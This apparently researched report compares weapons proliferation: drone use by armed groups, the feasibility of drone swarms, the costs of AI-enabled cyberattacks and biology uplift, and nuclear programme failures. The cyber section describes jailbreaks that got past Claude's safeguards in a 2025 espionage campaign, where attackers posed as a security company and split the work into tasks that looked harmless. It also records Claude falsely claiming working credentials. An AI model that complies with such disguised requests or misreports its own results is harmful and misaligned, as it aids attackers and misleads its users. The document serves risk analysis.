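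A newer count is much higher. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, reports in *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) that 469 non-state groups had attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. ACLED counts only groups that have carried out an attack, so its total should be lower than the earlier one if both covered the same kinds of group at the same time. But drones have spread since the earlier research, and ACLED also includes small militias and gangs. Myanmar, which has many local armed groups, has one of the world's highest rates of drone use by such groups, according to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

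Neither total is a count of autonomous weapons. In the UN survey, governments most often reported that groups used drones to scout, and swarm attacks were among the rarest uses. The report mentions artificial intelligence mainly as a future concern.

| Group | Drones | Help from a state | Who chose the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State in Iraq and Syria | Shop-bought quadcopters for scouting and dropping explosives | None known | Pilots |
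| Houthis (Yemen) | Reconnaissance drones and long-range attack drones | Weapons and training from Iran | People, often before launch |
| Hezbollah (Lebanon) | Surveillance and attack drones | Iran | People |
| JNIM (Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger) | Commercial quadcopters carrying explosives | None known | Pilots |
| Islamic State West Africa Province (mainly Nigeria) | Commercial quadcopters carrying explosives | None known | Pilots |
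| Jalisco New Generation Cartel (Mexico) | Drones flown by a dedicated unit | None known | Pilots |
| Forces fighting for Libya's UN-backed government, 2020 | Kargu attack drones | Turkey | Disputed |

The Houthis have the most capable drones of the non-state groups covered here, largely thanks to Iran. In 2023 Britain gave the UN evidence that Iran had supplied them with advanced weapons despite a Security Council resolution. *Cheap Drones, Expensive Consequences*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, attributes Hezbollah's drones to Iranian help as well. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting the army, get their drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, according to ACLED research reported in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). The Emirates deny arming the group.

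A sponsor can give a group weapons that the group could never have developed itself, and that group may then supply others. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that in 2024 authorities in Puntland, a region of Somalia, intercepted five armed commercial drones that the Houthis had sent to militants there.

Groups without a sponsor mostly buy civilian drones. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, first attacked with an explosive drone in 2023. Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa* reports that ACLED has counted at least 69 JNIM drone strikes in Burkina Faso and Mali. Drone attacks have increased even faster in Colombia, where ACLED recorded one in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). Colombia's defence ministry put the 2025 total at 333.

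The Jalisco cartel has its own unit of drone operators, according to *Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025* (2025), a report by the risk consultancy Solace Global. A cartel can easily afford the drones, so it is more likely to lack expertise than money. Mexican intelligence warned Ukraine that cartel members had joined its foreign legion to learn to use drones, Kyunghyang Shinmun reports.

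As far as anyone has shown, people chose the targets in all of these cases except the disputed Libyan one. Even a Houthi drone that flies hundreds of kilometres by itself usually goes to a location someone entered beforehand, as a cruise missile does.

In the clearest recent report of a drone choosing its own victims, the drone belonged to a state. In August 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians outside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and The Week reports that AI is believed to have guided it from start to finish. That is hard to prove from wreckage, because a pilot may still have controlled the drone even if its onboard computer had software that could guide it.

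### Could a million small drones be a weapon of mass destruction?

Russell argues that anyone able to assemble enough small autonomous weapons would have a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines devices a few centimetres across, each with all its AI built into a special-purpose chip. He says a million of them would fit in a standard shipping container.

The volume is about right. A 40-foot container holds roughly 67 cubic metres, which leaves each of a million devices 67 cubic centimetres, or a cube about four centimetres wide. But no such weapon is on sale. When Russell wrote, full autonomy required a quadcopter about 50 centimetres across, and the $440 drone is still a fairly large machine. If each drone took up a space 50 centimetres square and 15 centimetres high, a million would fill about 560 containers.

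The war in Ukraine offers a crude benchmark for casualties from drones. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) reports that the country can make more than 8 million FPV drones a year, or about 670,000 a month. The Week reports that Russia suffers tens of thousands of casualties a month and that drones cause up to 90% of them. If the total is 30,000 and drones cause 90%, about one soldier is killed or wounded for every 25 drones that Ukraine could build.

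| Drones | Cost at $440 each | 40-foot containers | Killed or wounded, at one per 25 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $440,000 | 1 | 40 |
| 10,000 | $4.4 million | 6 | 400 |
| 100,000 | $44 million | 56 | 4,000 |
| 1 million | $440 million | 560 | 40,000 |

The last column could be badly wrong in either direction. Ukraine may not build or launch as many drones as it could, and it aims many at vehicles. Soldiers spread out, dig in and shoot back, which a crowd at a concert can't do. But Ukraine's pilots are skilled at finding targets, and a swarm without pilots would have to find its own targets. Several drones might also attack the same person, and people would run indoors once the attack began.

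Still, 40,000 casualties would be mass destruction by any definition, and that number is at the lower end of Russell's range of tens of thousands to, eventually, millions. The price is almost exactly what the Office of Technology Assessment's cheapest nuclear route would cost in today's money, and that route was open only to a state that could build in public. If Russell's tiny devices ever cost $10 each, a million of them would cost $10 million, which many criminal gangs could afford.

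Obtaining a million drones would be much harder than paying for them. Ukraine's more than 160 FPV drone companies can each make about 50,000 a year on average, so a typical company would need 20 years to produce a million. A million quadcopters would also require four million motors and a million batteries. The AI may be the easiest component to get in bulk. The Fourth Law says it designed its AI module so that factories could make hundreds of thousands a month (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding*).

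Explosives would be another obstacle. A million drones would need 100 tonnes if each carried 100 grams, and 1,100 tonnes if each carried 1.1 kilograms, the weight of the Kargu's warhead. Someone would also have to store the drones and explosives safely, keep the batteries charged and replace the drones that stopped working.

O'Neill et al. doubt that a group outside government could buy, convert and prepare very large numbers of drones without leaving "a significant footprint". That seems right for a million drones, but less so for 10,000. Ukrainian manufacturers split their production among dozens of small sites to protect it from Russian attack, so drones can be assembled without one big factory. Aum Shinrikyo also ran chemical and biological facilities that the Japanese police didn't know about. A group with a few million dollars and a plausible business as cover might prepare many drones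 before anyone noticed.

It would then have to launch them. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian military sites with drones it had smuggled into Russia months earlier, 117 of them by its own count (Daily Maverick, 2025). Ukraine was a government at war, with an intelligence service to plan the attack. A swarm of 10,000 would be about 85 times as large. Companies already fly more than 3,000 drones at once in light shows, but they do it in the open, with central control and no explosives.

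Defences would stop some of the swarm. Jamming, the usual defence against small drones, does little against those with no radio link. Nets, walls and closed doors still work, as does gunfire against small numbers of drones. Small batteries also limit the drones' range, so attackers would have to release them close to their victims. It is unclear whether a city could protect its people from 10,000 drones arriving within a few minutes, because no city has had to try.

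For the next few years, only states will be able to deploy a swarm large enough to kill tens of thousands. Russia makes more than 6 million drones a year, or about a million every two months. A non-state group could afford a swarm that would kill hundreds, which would be among the worst terrorist attacks in history but far less deadly than a nuclear explosion.

Russell proposes watching for bulk purchases, which suits this pattern because it targets quantity. He also wants drone manufacturers to check who their customers are. Kasapoglu of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says Ukraine's manufacturers rely heavily on Chinese sensors, motors and batteries. China's government is therefore well placed to spot suspicious orders, if it wants to. Suspicious orders will get harder to spot as legitimate demand grows, because an order for 10,000 motors hardly stands out in an industry that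 uses tens of millions.

### The case that cheap drones are not enough

Andrea and Mauro Gilli made the best-known argument against worrying about the spread of drones in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), which they summarised for The Diplomat in *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016). They argued that a drone has little military use without communications, trained crews, maintenance and commanders who know what to do with it. They compared counting a country's drones to counting its trains without asking how much railway it has.

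Their examples mostly concerned large drones. France spent about 15 years trying to build a long-range surveillance drone before giving up and buying the American Reaper. Iraq's first drone strike killed Iraqi soldiers instead of Islamic State fighters. Even the United States, with millions of hours of experience, attributed about 40% of its drone mishaps to human error. They added that rifles and off-the-shelf software could defeat many drones, and that terrorists would get more for their money from mortars and car bombs.

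They concluded that only the richest and most advanced countries could use drones well enough to change the global balance of military power. A group could still use drones to kill a hundred soldiers in Mali without changing that balance.

Some of their predictions have not held up. In 2016 they cited Turkey as a country that had failed to match even the Predator, the Reaper's less sophisticated predecessor. Turkey now sells its Bayraktar TB2 and Akinci drones to African governments. Ukraine isn't among the world's richest countries, yet it has fought Russia's much larger army to a deadlock largely with drones. Ukrainian estimates cited in Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025) attribute more than 70% of both sides' battlefield losses in 2025 to drones. Those estimates come from a government that has an interest in promoting its drones, but few observers doubt that the share is large.

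Many of ACLED's 469 armed groups have easy access to mortars and car bombs, but their choice to use drones shows that they don't find those weapons a full substitute.

The war supports the Gillis' argument about organisation, however. Ukraine signed drone contracts worth about $8 billion in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). At that rate it will spend $16 billion this year, more than ICAN's estimate of what China spent on its nuclear arsenal in 2025. Combat units order through an online marketplace, and items in stock arrive in nine days on average. Soldiers earn points for confirmed hits, with an extra point if the drone used the new guidance module, and can exchange their points for more equipment.

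No armed group could copy all of this. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), who interviewed people in Ukraine, argue that NATO countries should worry about the spread of such "ecosystems" as well as the drones. A country with suppliers, software developers and experienced pilots can replace a weapon that stops working, but a batch of drones bought by an armed group may become useless as soon as the enemy changes its jammers.

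Autonomy weakens part of the Gillis' argument because it replaces some of the skill they thought would be scarce. Steering an FPV drone into a moving vehicle takes a lot of practice, but Euromaidan Press reports that pilots need only 30 minutes of training on Ukraine's AI-guided drones. That training doesn't teach anyone to find targets, handle explosives or coordinate an attack with troops on the ground, but autonomy removes one of the slowest steps in building a drone unit.

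An armed group can attack with drones without the wider organisation to support them. In October 2025 Islamic State West Africa Province used armed drones in four simultaneous attacks on Nigerian positions, killing five soldiers and burning a base, but the army drove the attackers back and killed 50 of them. The Houthis have hit oil facilities and airports in much richer countries, but Iran supplied the weapons and trained the people who used them.

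## What does it cost to turn an AI model to cyberattack or biological weapons work?

An AI model can now take over a simulated company network for about $170, so the cost of running a model stops almost nobody from attempting a cyberattack. Attackers still need a model that will follow their instructions, a way into a real network, and a way to avoid its defenders. In biology, advice from a model is just as cheap but has made much less difference. In the largest published trial, beginners with AI models were no more likely to finish a series of laboratory tasks than beginners with only the internet.

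### The 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures their hacking skills on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete them. AISI's later post, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, estimates 20 hours.

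The paper compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI limited how many tokens each run could use. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and customers pay by the token. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

Raising the token limit to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. Opus 4.6's average rose to 15.6 steps, and its best run reached 22. A user can get this improvement by spending more money, without any extra skill.

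The reported costs are low. The online summary *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* gives a cost of about £65 per attempt for Opus 4.6. Rob Bowley's blog post on AISI's paper, *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, puts the model's best run at about $80, nearly the same amount.

Spending more on the same model soon stops being worthwhile, though. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same number of steps, about six for Opus 4.6. If that pattern continued, an average run would need almost 700 times as many tokens to finish all 32 steps and would cost about $54,000. This is only a rough estimate because the later steps are harder, but attackers would have done better to wait for the next model.

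In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

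### From cost per attempt to cost per success

Failed attempts cost money too, so the useful figure is:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Estimating the cost of a successful attack requires a cost per attempt and a success rate from the same model. Dividing Opus 4.6's $80 per attempt by Mythos Preview's 30% success rate would give about $270, which is misleading because Opus 4.6 never finished the attack and Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token.

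Bowley estimated that a Mythos Preview run cost about $880, partly because he assumed the harder steps would take more tokens. At three or four runs per success, each success cost roughly $2,900–3,500. He calculated that a human expert would do the same job in 14 hours for $1,750–2,625, and concluded that the human was still cheaper and more reliable.

Bowley's estimate for the model is probably too high. AISI capped Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens, which cost about $80 with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's tokens are five times the price, so a full run would cost about $400, or $1,300 per success. With the newer version's 60% success rate, the cost per success falls to about $670. If AISI's later estimate of 20 hours is right, the human would cost about $2,500–3,800 at Bowley's hourly rates, more than he thought.

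AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route for the attacker to find. Building it took five months, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the simulation in every run they completed. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The median costs in the table come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

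| Range | Model | Cost per attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | About $80 | None | No success to price |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | About $400 (estimate) | 3 of 10 | About $1,300 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | About $400 (estimate) | 6 of 10 | About $670 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | $429 (median) | 11 of 11 | About $429 |
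| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 (median) | 12 of 12 | About $168 |

The last two figures are approximate. A few expensive runs could push the average above the median, and a model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 might still fail sometimes. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were only 78%, about the lowest that fits this result, a success would cost around $215. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

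An attacker who ran an equally good open-weight model on rented chips would pay a similar amount. The two servers that can hold a large open-weight model together rent for about $32 an hour, so a run of 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time, would cost about $490. No open-weight model is that good yet, but AISI thinks one may appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

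Low prices matter most to an attacker with many possible targets. Leaving aside the risk of arrest, an attack is worth trying if the payoff multiplied by the chance of success exceeds the cost. If an attacker has a 1% chance of getting into a real company and making money from it, a $168 attempt is worthwhile when success would bring in more than $16,800, while a $2,500 attempt by a human expert would need a payoff above $250,000. Cheap attacks therefore put at risk many small organisations that a skilled criminal would once have ignored.

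### Real networks have defenders

These prices are for simulated attacks, which leave out some of the hardest parts of a real one. In The Last Ones, AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, nobody was defending it, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once given access to them.

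Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team responded to alerts. AISI had turned off one of the protections built into Windows because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although the models had no login details. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, cautions that the result doesn't prove that a model could evade a capable security team. He adds that many real companies may be less secure than the simulated one.

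AI defenders can make attacks much less successful. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI models attacked several simulated networks, first without defenders and then with other AI models defending them. The attackers' success rate was 41–100% without defenders and 0–55% with them. On one set of small networks, the best defences stopped the attackers from reaching any of their targets, for as little as $1.31 per session. AI can therefore make defence cheap too, at least for organisations that use it. However, the strongest attacker in the study was Opus 4.6, and the newest models are much better.

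Newer models may not be better at hiding. Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks, compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's average success rate at finding and exploiting software flaws was 100%, up from Sol's 85%, but its rate at evasion was only 52%, up from 51%. Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. Irregular presumably meant something tougher than Zero Energy, which was also a hardened network.

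The tests also understate the models' abilities in some ways. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The models could do better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or help from a skilled person. For example, a human attacker could trick an employee into giving away a password, then let the model take over.

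### Getting a model to obey

AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, but a paying customer would have to get around those safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, about one request in twelve would still get through to GPT-6 Astra, but an attack needs many steps, and OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts and restricts them further.

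Beating the safeguards mostly takes skilled people's time. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

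Ten hours of an expert's time would cost less than $2,000 at Bowley's rates. A criminal gang could more easily afford that than find someone as skilled as AISI's testers. The gang might also have to pay again each time the developer fixed the weakness or closed the account. With an open-weight model, it would avoid most of these costs.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known real case also shows how much people still had to do in 2025. That November, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a few. Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but it published little evidence that outsiders could check.

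Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and built the system that gave Claude its instructions. They made about four to six important decisions in each attack, such as whether to move from exploring a network to breaking in, and which data to take. They got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security company and splitting each attack into tasks that looked harmless.

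Claude also made mistakes that its users had to catch. It sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. These mistakes would have seriously handicapped an attacker who couldn't spot them.

A state apparently ran this campaign, but others could have afforded it, because the hackers used a commercial AI model and mostly standard, freely available hacking tools. A government did have other advantages, since it knew which secrets it wanted, could use them, and could protect its hackers from arrest. But many criminal gangs also have skilled hackers and operate from countries that leave them alone, so a gang could probably have run a similar campaign for profit.

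A year later, AI-assisted attacks had become much more common. The NCSC received more reports of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may come from organisations looking harder for signs of AI. One attack that month disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but the government has not named those responsible.

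The NCSC found that attackers in these recent incidents exploited old weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no abilities ordinary attackers lacked. It attributes the change to the attacks' speed, persistence and low cost, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. This is what we would expect if running a model had become cheap but breaking into a well-defended network had not. The most serious attacks may still come mainly from governments. The NCSC's annual report names Russia, China and other hostile states as the likely source of AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*.

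### The biology trial

An AI model can carry out most of a cyberattack itself because the work takes place on computers. In biology, it can usually only advise a person, so its effect depends on how much more that person achieves with it than with other available help. Researchers call this difference uplift.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of uplift in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biological questions turned off.

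Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models but no laboratory instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The five tasks used a harmless virus and represented the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

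Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that the models hindered people, and so few people in either group succeeded that the result doesn't rule out a real benefit. Biology experts and experienced forecasters had expected the tasks to be easier and the models to help more. They predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without.

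The models did help with some of the work. Of the participants who had them, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (which would mean the models made success less likely) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

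Even on an optimistic reading, most beginners would still fail. For the three central tasks together, the same method gives an estimate that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.3, with an upper limit of 2.35. Without AI, 6.6% succeeded, so the rate with AI would be about 9%, or about 16% at the upper limit.

The participants' experience suggests why. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to avoid contaminating them. The models often gave wrong answers when participants asked which materials they needed, and beginners couldn't easily spot the errors. Participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells. Over the weeks, those with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped.

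The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and their successors are much better at science. Users may also have become better at asking for help. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst case. But the trial was easier than the real task in one important way, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. A hidden group would have to obtain both without attracting attention.

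The UK government was more worried in December 2025, when it reported AISI's finding that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't previously have done. Both findings can be true, because a beginner using a model can complete one difficult procedure and still be unable to complete the whole series.

### Experts gain more

Someone who already knows biology can ask a model better questions and spot its mistakes. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be one reason trained researchers have worked successfully with AI systems while their own participants struggled. In the trial, people with slightly more biology experience didn't benefit measurably more, but none was close to being an expert.

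Developers are most concerned about experts and well-funded groups. Before releasing a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes its abilities and risks. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources, but that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

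This is a company's assessment of its own product, and outsiders can't easily repeat the tests. If it is right, AI in biology most helps people who already have laboratories and trained staff. Most of them work for governments, universities and companies. That partly supports the idea that these weapons will stay with states, but because of the skill and equipment needed rather than the price of AI. A trained scientist could still act alone, as the FBI believes happened with the 2001 anthrax letters.

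### Why cheap advice does not make laboratory work cheap

Suppose a project needs a good plan and competent laboratory work, and a group has a 50% chance of getting the plan right and a 5% chance of doing the work properly. Its overall chance of success is 2.5%. Perfect advice on the plan would raise that to 5%. To raise it further, the group would need more skilled laboratory workers, better equipment or more attempts.

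In a cyberattack, the computer shows almost at once whether a step has worked, and the model can try something else for a few more dollars. In biological weapons work, a person may wait days to learn that a laboratory experiment has failed, often without learning why. Each attempt also uses up materials that someone has to order.

The trial gives a rough idea of the difference. Its 153 participants, all beginners, attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total, and nine completed the three central tasks. That is about 2,500 hours per success, more than a year of full-time work, compared with $168 and 15 hours of computer time for a takeover of Zero Energy. An organised group would do better because it could pick its most talented members and let them help one another, which the participants were not allowed to do. But it would also have to make and use a weapon,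 which is much harder and which the trial did not cover.

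## How often do weapons programmes fail or get stopped, and would AI programmes?

Of the 17 states known to have launched a nuclear weapons programme, ten got the bomb. The others failed mainly because they ran their programmes badly, and foreign attacks on programmes usually only delayed them. The largest AI projects would be easier to find and damage than a secret enrichment plant, because they need huge buildings, a lot of electricity and chips that few companies make. But the same capability needs fewer chips every year, and destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

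### How nuclear programmes ended

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 states known to have at least explored the idea of nuclear weapons since the late 1930s. Of these, 17 launched a programme and ten acquired weapons they could deliver, a success rate of 59% for programmes and 32% for states that showed any interest. Fourteen states dropped the idea before starting a programme, and seven started one but failed.

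The overall rate hides a sharp change around 1970, which Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, describes.

| Start of programme | Programmes | Got the bomb | Average time to the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| Since 1970 (as of 2012) | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

Six of the seven recent nuclear programmes that hadn't produced a bomb had failed by 2012. The seventh, Iran's, still isn't known to have produced one.

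Over this period, nuclear knowledge and equipment became easier to get, so programmes should have become faster. Hymans considers the Non-Proliferation Treaty the best of the usual explanations for the slowdown, but points out that it became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. Money wasn't the main problem either. China built its bomb after a famine, while Iraq and Libya spent their oil wealth on programmes that failed.

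He blames management. Building a bomb requires large numbers of scientists who cooperate, think for themselves and admit mistakes, but the rulers behind recent programmes have mostly relied on fear and greed. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team how long he needed to get the first machine running. The man thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and in the rush the team produced a rotor that cracked on its first test.

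Libya did even worse. It bought everything the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan had to sell, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied both countries' records, describes the disarray in War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*. Libyan scientists often didn't come to work. Technicians left equipment unopened because they feared the unstable electricity supply would break it, and sand clogged the research reactor's pipes. The scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s without making progress.

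She and Hymans disagree about how close Iraq came to building nuclear weapons. He thinks its programme had fallen apart internally before the 1991 Gulf War. She thinks it had begun to make progress after a reorganisation, and that Iraq would most likely have had them by the mid-1990s if Saddam hadn't invaded Kuwait. If she is right, Hymans's count includes at least one programme that was stopped by a war rather than by its own managers.

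His explanation also has a weakness that he partly concedes. The quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure, so analysts can end up calling a programme badly managed because it failed. Seventeen programmes are too few to separate the effect of management from the effects of other differences between, say, Britain in the 1940s and Libya in the 1980s.

### Osirak, and what bombing achieves

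In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. Hymans argues that the raid started a nuclear programme, though people often cite it as proof that bombing can stop one. Before the raid, Saddam had vague intentions and had put his best nuclear scientist under house arrest. Afterwards he released the scientist and put him in charge of a dedicated weapons project. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam also committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money.

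Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources, partly supports both sides of the dispute. It found that the raid made Saddam more determined and triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. But the raid also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route, and ten years later it still had no bomb.

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, including the one on Osirak. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks had less effect, because the bombers missed or didn't know where the important sites were. In 1991, for instance, American aircraft heavily damaged some Iraqi plants but didn't attack others that the United States didn't know about or couldn't locate.

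A weapons programme is much harder to delay by attack when it is spread across several sites. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, notes that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on a single main facility, so Israel could delay either programme with one raid. By his count, an attacker would have had to destroy six sites to set Iran's programme back significantly.

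Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the successful strikes came long before the target was close to a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

Sabotage can be harder to detect than bombing. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, infected Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while showing operators normal readings, and Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges.

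It is unclear how long this delayed Iran. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that internal US government estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the RUSI Journal a year later that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the attacks, and that the worm may have helped Iran by alerting it to weaknesses. Hymans recommends very careful thought before using such sabotage, because an attack can give unhappy scientists a patriotic reason to work harder.

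In June 2025 Israel and the United States went much further and bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the remaining plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June. IAEA inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

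The inspectors have also lost track of Iran's uranium. Before the war, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short step from the 90% used in weapons. That could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The agency would normally check such material every month, but it now relies on satellite images, which show vehicles coming and going at the tunnels where Iran stored the uranium but not what they carry.

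The attacks may have delayed an Iranian bomb by years, because plants are slow to rebuild. But the attacks also made it harder to know whether Iran is building a bomb.

### Would AI programmes fail from within?

A coercive ruler could ruin an AI project in much the same way. Skilled researchers would leave if they could, and staff who were afraid to report a failed experiment would waste a lot of computing power.

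But an AI programme more often falls behind than fails completely, because it doesn't have to reach a single threshold to be useful. Iraq's nuclear programme had produced nothing usable after ten years because a bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material. An AI developer whose latest training run goes wrong can go back to its previous model. Z.ai and MiniMax, for example, sold models that were behind the frontier.

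An AI project is also easier for its own leaders to check. Saddam's scientists promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be, and he had no way to judge their progress. A ruler who knows nothing about AI can still have outsiders test a model against rival models. Developers can prepare a model for well-known tests, but they can't easily pass off a broken one as a success.

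Management matters least to people who use somebody else's model. Libya had crates of centrifuge parts but couldn't assemble them. A downloaded model is already complete, so its users need some engineers to run it but don't need a research institution.

### Chips, power and buildings

Training a frontier model from scratch exposes much more. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 195,000 H100 chips for 100 days and draw about 270 megawatts. An IT professor quoted in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) says data centres are hard to hide. Satellites can spot the construction site, the cooling equipment and the power lines years before the first chip arrives.

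They can't see what a large data centre is being used for. It might be serving films, running an office assistant or training a cyberweapon, and it can switch from one to another overnight. An enrichment plant, by contrast, is suspicious in itself if the state has renounced nuclear weapons.

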